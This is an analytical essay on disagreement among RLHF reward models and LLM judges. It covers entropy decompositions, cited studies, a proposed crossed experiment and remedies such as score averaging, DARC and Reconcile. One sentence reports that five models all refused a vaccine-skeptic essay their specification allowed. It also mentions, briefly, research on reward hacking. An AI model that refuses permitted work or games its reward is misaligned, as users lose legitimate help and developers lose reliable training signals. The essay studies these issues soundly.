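Many of the judgments used to train reward models look like mistakes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response above the chosen one, although every model had trained on the opposite label. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice.

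The team also had GPT-4 label pairs held out of training. On the 500 pairs where the ten models' scores most strongly contradicted the human label, GPT-4's label matched the human one only 16.4% of the time. Flipping the labels on the worst fifth of the training data made those pairs more useful for training. But the team had also used GPT-4 to clean the data on which it measured the improvement, so this method could count a rater's unusual but considered view of harm as an error.

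Accuracy is an average over many pairs, so two models that each match 69% of labels could be reliable on different topics, and one could be much better on health advice. Their equal accuracy supports the argument only if it also holds on pairs like the fasting one. Even 200 such pairs would leave a margin of error of about 6 points on each model's accuracy.

Two reward models that still disagree after retraining with new seeds may only need more labels. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models persists across model sizes and releases, but it largely disappeared when the Oxford team trained both on about 100,000 preference pairs.

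The weakest step in inferring indeterminacy from disagreement is the assumption that good models would agree if there were a fact of the matter. If no label reflects whether a three-day fast would injure a particular user, two models could extrapolate differently even though one of them would be right.

Using disagreement as a sign of indeterminacy also requires that good models tend to disagree when there is no fact of the matter, but there is good reason to expect that they tend to agree in those cases.

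### Uncertainty within and between models

Under Bradley-Terry training, each reward model predicts the chance p that a rater will choose the fasting plan. The uncertainty in one such prediction, in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. For a group of models, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, and it has two parts:

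- within models = the average of H(p) over the models
- between models = total − within models

| Predicted chance that a rater chooses the plan | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 52%, half 48% | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| One model 69%, one model 23% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All models 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

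In the three middle rows, half the models rank the plan higher and half rank the refusal higher, so all three rows would have the same flip rate. But the models at 52% and 48% both predict a close vote, while those at 95% and 5% predict landslides in opposite directions. The row with 69% and 23% is the invented example from the first section, and most of its uncertainty lies within the models.

Suppose the fasting case is indeterminate and competent raters therefore split evenly. The correct prediction is 50%, and every well-trained model should come close to it. Tiny differences would still put some models on each side of 50%, so flips would be common, but the between-model part would be near zero. If half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%, at least half of them are badly wrong about how people vote. That points to a problem in training, whether or not the case is indeterminate.

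Researchers often call the within-model part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance, and the between-model part epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance. *RewardUQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry assumption counts all variation in the labels as chance. Under this assumption, each response has a fixed true score, so any uncertainty about that score is ignorance.

When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that one response is preferred over another, this means only that it gave the two responses equal scores. The responses could be tied, raters could be firmly split, or the case could be indeterminate, so high uncertainty within each model doesn't prove indeterminacy.

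Some researchers instead assume that the scores themselves vary at random. As *RewardUQ* notes, this pulls the predicted probability toward 50%. For example, a score gap of 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 4.5 predicts that 57% of raters will choose the plan, but so does a fixed gap of 0.27. The share of raters who choose each response therefore can't show which description is right.

### What more labels would reveal

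Collecting more labels should reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from real splits in the labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this with an LLM judge, not a reward model, on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions revealed almost everything about the die's bias, and others revealed nothing. A small statistical model then combined the judge's prediction with up to ten actual rolls.

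As rolls accumulated, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's unpredictability stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when it gave only the fact that the die was weighted, although the judge's errors were about equally large in both cases.

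Dice don't have opinions, and people do. Lail points out that one label per person can't separate lasting disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. Asking the same people again can. Suppose that a vote splits evenly between the plan and the refusal:

| How raters choose | Same person repeats the choice | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each always picks the same side | 100% | 50% |
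| Each picks their own side 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% |

A high repeat rate would rule out carelessness as the main cause of the split. It wouldn't show whether one group is consistently mistaken.

### How labels can turn a toss-up into a disagreement

Good models can be expected to agree on a toss-up only if they learn how people's votes were split, but most preference data record only a single vote or the majority's choice.

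Majority labels exaggerate small leads, so they can make a modest difference between two groups of raters look like a sharp disagreement between reward models. If 60% of people prefer the plan, a reward model that learns from single votes should predict about 60%. If each label is instead the majority choice of five people, the plan wins 68% of the time, and with 25 people it wins 85% of the time. Suppose that only 40% of another developer's raters prefer the plan. Reward models trained on single votes would predict 60% and 40%, a disagreement of 0.03 bits. Models trained on majorities of 25 would predict 85% and 15%, a disagreement of 0.38 bits.

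Single votes avoid this exaggeration but make the labels depend more on chance. If a training set has five pairs like the fasting one, each with one label, and people split evenly on all of them, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of the five labels favor the same kind of response. Copies of a reward model that differ only in their seeds are trained on the same five labels, so they would probably learn the same accidental preference. Reward models trained on different data could learn opposite preferences.

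*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of votes in such cases, because reducing the votes to one label discards the disagreement that a model should learn to predict. Consistent with this argument, the reward models trained on MultiPref's majority labels were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

Image classifiers provide an analogy. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, eight classifiers learned from majority labels to name the emotions in photographs of faces. People disagreed about 88% of the photographs that the classifiers disagreed about, 59% of those that all eight agreed on, and 72% overall. Disagreement between the classifiers was some evidence that a photograph was ambiguous, but agreement was little evidence that it was clear. Blurry or unusual images could confuse both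 people and models, so the 88% doesn't show that those photographs had no correct answer.

### Ten reward models on a toss-up

Wang and colleagues' ten reward models all scored two responses about equally when a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted. The average score gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models.

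If the gaps follow a bell curve, about half of such models would rank one response higher and half the other. But a gap of 0.22 corresponds to a prediction of only 55%, so even models that rank the responses differently predict a close vote. Differences between models account for about 0.01 bits of the uncertainty.

When Wang and colleagues sorted all the training pairs by average gap, the spread across models was smallest in the middle and larger at both ends. They interpret this as weaker consensus on strong preferences and on wrong labels. But a wider spread need not mean more flips. On a request for a singer's home address, for example, the average gap in favor of the refusal was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The gap varied more across models than it did on the running question, but almost no model would score the response that gave an address higher than the refusal.

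For pairs with an average gap near zero, GPT-4 matched the human labels 54.4% of the time, close to chance. A new reward model trained only on the pairs ranked between the lowest 20% and 40% was also right about half the time. These labels contain almost no learnable pattern, as one would expect from ties, random labeling or indeterminacy. The running question looks like an ordinary tie, because both responses ask for the same kind of information.

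Removing such pairs can improve training but makes them harder to study. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted pairs from Anthropic's data into robust, non-robust and ambiguous ones, and reported that a reward model trained only on the robust pairs produced a better assistant than a reward model trained on all of them. A reward model trained only on robust pairs would also have few close votes in its training data.

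### What each cause predicts

Different causes of disagreement should lead to different results when a researcher changes one part of the process. The table applies to reward models trained on every rater's vote, and "more labels" means more votes from the same kind of people.

| Cause | More labels | New seeds | New base models | Added context | Clearer guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Disagreement shrinks | Order changes at random | Order changes at random | Little effect | Little effect |
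| Careless raters | A favorite emerges | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if raters take more care |
| Inherited bias | Disagreement shrinks, perhaps slowly | The same lean returns | Order depends on the model family | Little effect | Little effect |
| Missing context | Models settle on a split vote | Only near-ties flip | Only near-ties flip | Raters agree once they know the user's situation | Little effect |
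| Different values or tastes | Models settle on a split vote | Only near-ties flip | Only near-ties flip | Split remains | Raters agree if the guidelines take a side |
| Indeterminacy | Models settle on a split vote | Only near-ties flip | Only near-ties flip | Split remains | Raters agree, but on different answers under different clarifications |

Training reward models with new seeds and base models can reveal problems in training, but it can't identify indeterminacy, because missing context and differences in values would produce the same results. Telling those two apart requires tests that involve people. Adding context helps most when the disagreement comes from raters imagining different users.

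If raters agree after a developer rewrites an instruction, they may have misunderstood the old wording, or the new wording may have decided something the old one left open. To distinguish these explanations, the developer could write two clarifications, both faithful to the original. One might tell raters to respect an informed adult's choices, and the other to avoid any plan that could cause serious injury. If both clarifications lead raters to prefer the same response, the original instruction probably settled the case but was badly worded, whereas if they lead to opposite preferences, it probably left the case open.

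This test resembles Fine's supervaluationism and shares its weakness, which is that someone has to decide which clarifications are faithful. Even this test doesn't clearly separate indeterminacy from differences in values. Raters' explanations would help, because they could show whether a rater thinks the other side is wrong or thinks nothing settles the question.

### Using disagreement to find flaws in written rules

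The closest published tests concern language models and LLM judges, not reward models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One was for an exciting story about 14-year-olds shoplifting, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored how far each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6. The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and found it was substantial on more than 70,000 requests.

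Three LLM judges voted on whether each answer from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification, which describes how its models should behave. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

When very different answers to the same request all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, under the specification, models had to assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. If a risky request could have a legitimate research purpose, answering breaks the second rule and refusing breaks the first. This resembles the indeterminacy that arises when several criteria have no fixed weights.

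The models could also have made more mistakes because these requests were harder. About 90% of the requests with the most disagreement had at least one answer that passed, so disagreement was far from proof that the rules conflicted.

Some passing answers differed in ways that the rules didn't rank. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models declined. Some also suggested safer ways to stay safe, others only declined, and the judges passed them all. A reward model would still have to put these answers in some order.

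Agreement could also hide a conflict. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the specification as allowing the essay.

The three judges often disagreed about the same answer. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42, which the team calls moderate agreement.

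Zhang and colleagues read the judges' explanations and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The judge o3 passed the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it omitted well-established science. The rule required factual accuracy but left unclear whether an omission could violate it.

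This is better evidence of an open question than two reward models preferring different responses, because each judge gave a reason that others can check. But an LLM judge's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict. The study also didn't report whether each judge would give the same verdict if asked again. That information would help distinguish different readings from random variation.

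### What happens when someone clarifies the rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of clearer rules on LLM judges. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and asked five open models whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85%. One of those two rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to most ordinary requests.

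The researchers then told all five judges to read the rules in the same way, using 12 methods borrowed from legal interpretation. These included a narrow reading that follows the literal words and a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges received no such instruction, so at least some of it came from different ways of reading the same text. The effect varied by rule, and only a few methods reduced disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

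In a separate experiment, they had a single judge apply each of the 12 methods, and they reworded five rules to make its verdicts more consistent. The table shows the average entropy of the verdicts on 5,000 conversations for two of the rules, where 0 means all 12 methods gave the same verdict.

| Original rule | Entropy | Reworded rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
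| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.027 |

The rule about torture shows that a clarification can settle a question by changing the standard. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it might break the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though He and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can subtly change a rule and doesn't guarantee that it matches what its author intended.

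The large drops in entropy therefore show that rewording can produce agreement, but not that the original rules had correct answers that the judge missed. The researchers selected each new wording mainly for consistency, and a rule that nearly every response satisfies will produce consistent verdicts whatever its author meant. Two faithful rewordings that both had low entropy but produced opposite verdicts would be much stronger evidence that the original rule was indeterminate.

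### Disagreement despite an explicit rubric

Judges can disagree even when the written standard determines the answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ratings from pairs of LLM judges that used the same rubric. They excluded a response from training when the two ratings were too far apart.

One question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to state that the refusal should stand. The response stated that overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. On a physiology question, the response gave the right answer but left out a required part of the explanation. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 and the DeepSeek model 2.63.

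People could reasonably disagree about the ethics of the bone marrow case, but the rubric specified how to grade it, so GPT-4o-mini's rating looks like a mistake. The physiology ratings are less clear because the rubric listed the missing item but not its point value.

Across four training runs, the researchers excluded 25.35% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating for 99.61% of the excluded responses, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it was systematically more lenient. It was probably less consistently lenient than the 99.61% suggests. If one judge is somewhat more lenient on average, nearly all the largest gaps will be in the same direction, even if the stricter judge sometimes gives the higher rating by a small margin.

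If one judge is consistently stricter than another, that suggests at least one of them is biased. The judges in the specification study showed no such pattern. Each was strict on some requests and lenient on others, which would be expected if they interpreted particular rules differently. Random errors could also produce this mix, so a researcher would need to repeat the judgments to see which differences recur.

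Leniency also affects rankings less than ratings. A judge that added one point to every rating would still put the responses in the same order. Checking whether two judges disagree about which response is better requires comparing their rankings of responses to the same prompt.

### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment would vary the possible causes in every combination, so that researchers could estimate the effect of each one while the others stay fixed. No published study appears to do this for reward models. One practical design would start with 20,000 preference pairs, five votes on each, and 300 separate test pairs. Researchers would train reward models on every combination of these conditions:

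| What varies | Versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Five per combination | Training noise |
| Base model | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Inherited bias |
| Preference data | First half, second half, or both | Chance in sampling and too little data |
| Labels | One vote per pair, or all five | Whether single labels hide close votes |

This makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 reward models. For each test pair, the researchers would calculate how much of the variation in score gaps comes from each row and how much uncertainty there is between the models. If the gap depends mostly on the base model, inherited bias is the likely cause. If the gap differs between models trained on different halves of the data, and that difference shrinks when models train on both halves, the models need more labels. Three model families are too few to estimate how much families differ in general, but they would show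 which test pairs are sensitive to the choice of family.

People would judge the same 300 test pairs in four versions:

- with the original prompt and guidelines
- with details about the user, such as age and medical history
- with guidelines that emphasize an informed adult's choice
- with guidelines that emphasize avoiding injury

A separate group of 40 people would judge each version twice, a few weeks apart. The 96,000 judgments would cost around $100,000 or more at Lambert's estimate of at least a dollar each. Raters would choose a response, mark every response they considered reasonable, and give a reason for a sample of pairs. The repeated judgments would help identify the reporting mistakes that Guerdan and colleagues include in their model.

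The reward models could score the version with user details directly, because those details would be part of the prompt. New guidelines affect a reward model only through its training labels, so testing them would require new votes on the training pairs, though one base model would be enough.

The fasting pair would be a strong candidate for indeterminacy if it produced all of these results:

- Raters split, and most give the same answer weeks later.
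- The split remains when they know the user's age and health.
- Many mark both responses as reasonable, or defend one without finding a mistake in the case for the other.
- The two sets of guidelines lead to opposite choices, and people accept both as faithful to the original.
- Reward models trained on all five votes predict a close vote, whatever their seed, base model or half of the data.

The experiment should also include cases where the researchers know the answer, just as Lail knew the bias of each die. For clear errors, they could use pairs where one response contains a false statement that raters can check. For indeterminacy, they could teach raters the two rules for Fine's invented word "nice" and ask whether 14 is nice.

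The most demanding control would use factual questions that experts can answer but ordinary raters can't. Raters might split evenly on these, make the same choices when asked again, and consider both responses reasonable, even though one is correct. If the experiment often classified such pairs as indeterminate, it would be detecting the raters' shared ignorance, and researchers would need experts before concluding anything about the fasting plan.

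## What should be done about the disagreement when a language model is trained?

The right remedy depends on why the reward models disagree. A developer who averages their scores assumes the differences are mostly noise, while one who rewrites the labeling guidelines assumes the old ones did not settle some cases.

| Remedy | Cause it suits | What goes wrong with other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | Independent noise | Shared errors survive, and minority views disappear |
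| Penalize responses on which models disagree | Ignorance about unfamiliar responses | Training avoids good responses that merely divide people |
| Keep several rewards | Real differences among people | Training preserves mistakes as if they were points of view |
| Rewrite the guideline | A gap in the concept | The wording changes, but the reward models' faults remain |

### Three scores, different winners

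Suppose three reward models each score 16 responses to the fasting prompt, and the developer standardizes each model's scores across all 16. These are invented scores for two of the responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

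The plan scores higher on the mean and on the mean minus one standard deviation, but the refusal scores higher on the minimum and on the mean minus two standard deviations.

If the models differ only in their seeds, Model 3's low score for the plan is probably noise, and the mean is the best choice. If only Model 3 learned from many labels about health, its low score may reflect a real problem with the plan, and using the minimum preserves that score. If each model represents a third of the users, no way of combining the scores will satisfy everyone.

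Penalizing the standard deviation can also favor a response that every model ranks lower. Suppose the plan's scores were 0.4, 0.5 and 3.3, so that every model ranked it above the refusal. The one very high score would raise the standard deviation to 1.34, and the plan's penalized score would be 0.06, below the refusal's 0.12. The penalty grows with disagreement about how good a response is, even when the models agree about which response is better.

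### What averaging does to a split vote

Averaging reward models' scores reduces noise from random seeds, as the ensemble experiments showed, but it handles real differences in people's preferences badly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that standard preference training vastly overrepresents the majority when those preferences conflict.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the fasting plan, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An accurate Bradley-Terry model scores the plan log 1.5 higher than the other response. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ then raises the odds to the power 1/λ. If λ is 0.1 and the starting model gives both responses equally often, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained assistant gives the plan 98% of the time.

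Even the average reward of a diverse population can be impossible to learn. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that for any RLHF algorithm, there is a population whose mean reward is arbitrarily far from the algorithm's output. Votes don't always show how strongly people feel. Suppose 90% of people score the plan 1 point above the refusal, and the other 10% score it either 5 or 50 points below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plan gets about 66% of the votes either way. But on average, it leads by 0.4 points if the minority's gap is 5 and trails by 4.1 points if the gap is 50.

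### Choosing responses with disagreement in view

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, penalize disagreement when choosing among a language model's responses, without retraining the model. Their method takes several scores for each response and combines them into

V = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × score)).

V is close to the mean when β is small and close to the minimum when β is large. The gap between the mean and V, which the paper calls the risk premium, grows with the spread of the scores. DARC uses the same kind of formula to combine several reward models. For the three models in the table above, the plan wins by 0.68 to 0.20 when β = 1, and the refusal wins by 0.17 to 0.11 when β = 10, so the winner again depends on the chosen setting.

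The version of DARC that did best with human raters first finds every response whose V is close to the highest. It then selects the one with the smallest spread.

The paper's theory gives two reasons for a penalty. If the developer has too few ratings to estimate the average, the penalty should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings, so four times as many ratings would halve it. If people really disagree, any penalty that remains reflects a decision to avoid responses that divide them.

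DARC's main measure of disagreement uses a single reward model. The method rewords each response several times without changing its meaning and measures how much the score varies. This spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among human raters, or 0.41 after adjusting for average score and length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest spread, 64 were among the 100 that divided people most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

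People then rated the chosen responses on a ten-point scale:

| Measure | All prompts, best-of-n | All prompts, DARC | High-disagreement prompts, best-of-n | High-disagreement prompts, DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.56 | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 |
| Average spread | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average rating on the worst tenth of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 | 7.60 |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The average rating rises by 0.52 points in this comparison, but by 0.13 in an appendix that also compares absolute ratings.

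The higher average suggests that DARC partly corrects errors. If raters differed only in taste, choosing cautiously could narrow the spread, but there would be little reason to expect it to raise the average. A score that changes when someone rewords a response probably depends on surface features, so avoiding responses with unstable scores may help nearly everyone.

Zou and colleagues also tried DARC with three different reward models. Its choices scored higher than ordinary ones on 296 of 500 prompts and lower on 36. This is weak evidence that the responses were better, because DARC chose them using the same three models that scored them.

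*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind such penalties, which is that the more models or annotators disagree, the larger the error in the reward may be. Singha's method worked well in grid worlds and on simulated robots. For language models, the assumption fails when reward models share an error, because they can then agree on a wrong score. Differences in taste cause a milder problem, since the penalty then discourages responses that contain no error.

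### Keeping several rewards

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a distribution of reward functions instead of averaging conflicting rewards. The model writes n responses to each prompt. For each reward function, the main version of the method takes the highest score among them, then averages these highest scores across the reward functions. The model therefore scores best when its responses include a good one for each reward function.

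Suppose one reward function gives 1 to the fasting plan and 0 to the refusal, another does the reverse, and their weights are 60% and 40%. Training on the average reward favors always giving the plan. With two responses per prompt, and p as the chance that each one is the plan, the new objective is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4 × [1 − p²],

which is highest at p = 0.6. With four responses per prompt, the best value of p is about 0.53.

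In one experiment, the team trained a small network with two opposite reward functions. One rewarded numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards always averaged to zero, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training, but it learned to produce both kinds of answer with the new method. In another experiment, four reward functions each accepted correct math answers in a different length range. After ordinary training, Gemma 2 2B produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. With the new method, it produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall.

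The third experiment used eight judges for each math problem, of which six, three or one had the right answer. The new method was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the mean, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. But this test strongly favors it over the last two, which are the cautious methods. No answer can match both a right judge and a wrong one, so the minimum is always 0 and provides no training signal. With three right judges, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The mean minus the standard deviation is about −0.11, lower than the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts.

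Variety is useful in math because someone can check several answers and keep the right one. On the fasting question, variety could mean giving the plan to a random 60% of users and refusing the rest, regardless of their health or wishes. Keeping several rewards makes more sense if the assistant shows the user more than one response, or if a later step chooses a response to suit that user.

### Equally accurate models that conflict on individuals

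A developer who trains with only one reward model still has to choose which one. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases in which almost equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same individuals. They compare a baseline model with all competing models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance, and define two measures:

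- Ambiguity is the share of individuals for whom at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

On a US dataset used to predict rearrest, replacing the best linear model with another at most one percentage point less accurate would change at most 17% of predictions (the discrepancy). But the choice among these models could affect the predictions for 44% of people (the ambiguity). On a related dataset about violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

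For reward models, preference pairs would take the place of individuals. Discrepancy would be the largest share of pairs that any one competitor of similar accuracy ranks in the opposite order from the developer's reward model. Ambiguity would be the share of pairs that at least one of these competitors reverses. If three competitors each reversed 19% of the pairs, discrepancy would be 19%, but ambiguity could be anywhere from 19% to 57%, depending on how much the reversed pairs overlapped. Reporting both measures by topic could show whether rankings for health questions depend unusually heavily on the choice of reward model.

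Any such figures would probably be too low. Marx and colleagues could search all linear models within the tolerance, which nobody can do for large neural networks. When they tried only 1,100 models on the rearrest data, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

Adding a second criterion doesn't always settle the choice either. When the team looked for the rearrest model with the most equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 competing models came within one percentage point of the best result. The team recommends no general solution, but wants developers to report the conflict and give the people affected a say.

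### Making conflicting models converge

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose checking conflicting models against outcomes. Applied to reward models, their procedure, called Reconcile, would work like this:

1. Find the preference pairs on which two models' predictions differ by more than a set amount, such as 20 percentage points.
2. Separate the pairs on which one model predicts more votes for a response from those on which the other does.
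3. In one of these groups, compare each model's average prediction with how people actually voted. The two averages are far apart, so at least one must be wrong.
4. Shift the wrong model's predictions for that group by its average error, and repeat until few large conflicts remain.

For example, suppose that on questions like the fasting one, the first model predicts that 69% of raters will choose the plan, the second predicts 23%, and 60% actually do. Reconcile would raise the second model's predictions by 37 points. The models would then differ by 9 points, and the procedure could stop.

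In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five collections of tabular data about subjects such as income, credit and crime. It always finished within seven rounds and nearly always eliminated large disagreements, while errors generally fell. They also combined many models by reconciling one pair after another. Replacing two or three models with random guessing could badly damage a majority vote, but it did much less damage to the reconciled model. Simple averaging was sometimes more accurate than Reconcile.

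Behzad and colleagues describe majority voting as a compromise and Reconcile as a way to reach a consensus. The consensus rests on evidence, because the models move toward observed outcomes as well as toward each other. But it isn't unique, since reconciling models in different orders gave squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146 on one income dataset. Matching group averages also doesn't ensure accurate predictions for individual cases. Both models could predict 60% for every fasting question, even if nearly everyone prefers the plan for healthy adults and the refusal for people with diabetes.

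For reward models, the outcomes are raters' votes, so Reconcile can resolve disagreements about how raters choose. Using the result to judge which response is better requires a further assumption that the votes can't justify. If raters split evenly, two reconciled models could both predict 50%, and what the assistant does would have to be decided on some other basis.

### May a developer simply decide?

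A developer could settle the disagreement by writing a rule. In their study of model specifications, Zhang and colleagues suggest using conflicting interpretations to find where the rules need clearer definitions, more examples or explicit guidance on unusual cases.

One argument for publishing a rule is that someone will decide anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have to settle the matter, and they have substantial discretion in how they do it. Without a rule, the response to the fasting question could depend on who labeled a few similar pairs or on which base model was used. A published rule makes training more consistent and gives critics something specific to challenge.

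If the existing concept really leaves a gap, filling it isn't necessarily a mistake. Fine's rules for the invented word "nice" don't cover the number 14, so a new rule that includes 14 doesn't contradict them. Laws often fill gaps this way. The ordinary meaning of "adult" doesn't single out the eighteenth birthday, but courts and schools need a definite age.

A rule for a widely used assistant settles a contested question for every user, including those who had good reasons to prefer the other answer. The rule can also hide a mistake. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that when all models resolve a defect in the rules the same way, there is no visible disagreement.

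A developer has more freedom to decide some parts of the question than others. Judging whether a fast is safe for someone with diabetes requires medical evidence. The developer can let the user choose the length and format of a fasting plan. But the assistant needs a default for how much risk a healthy, informed adult may take. For example, the developer could have it ask about health conditions and then give the plan with warnings, and could publish the reasons for this default so that users can contest it.
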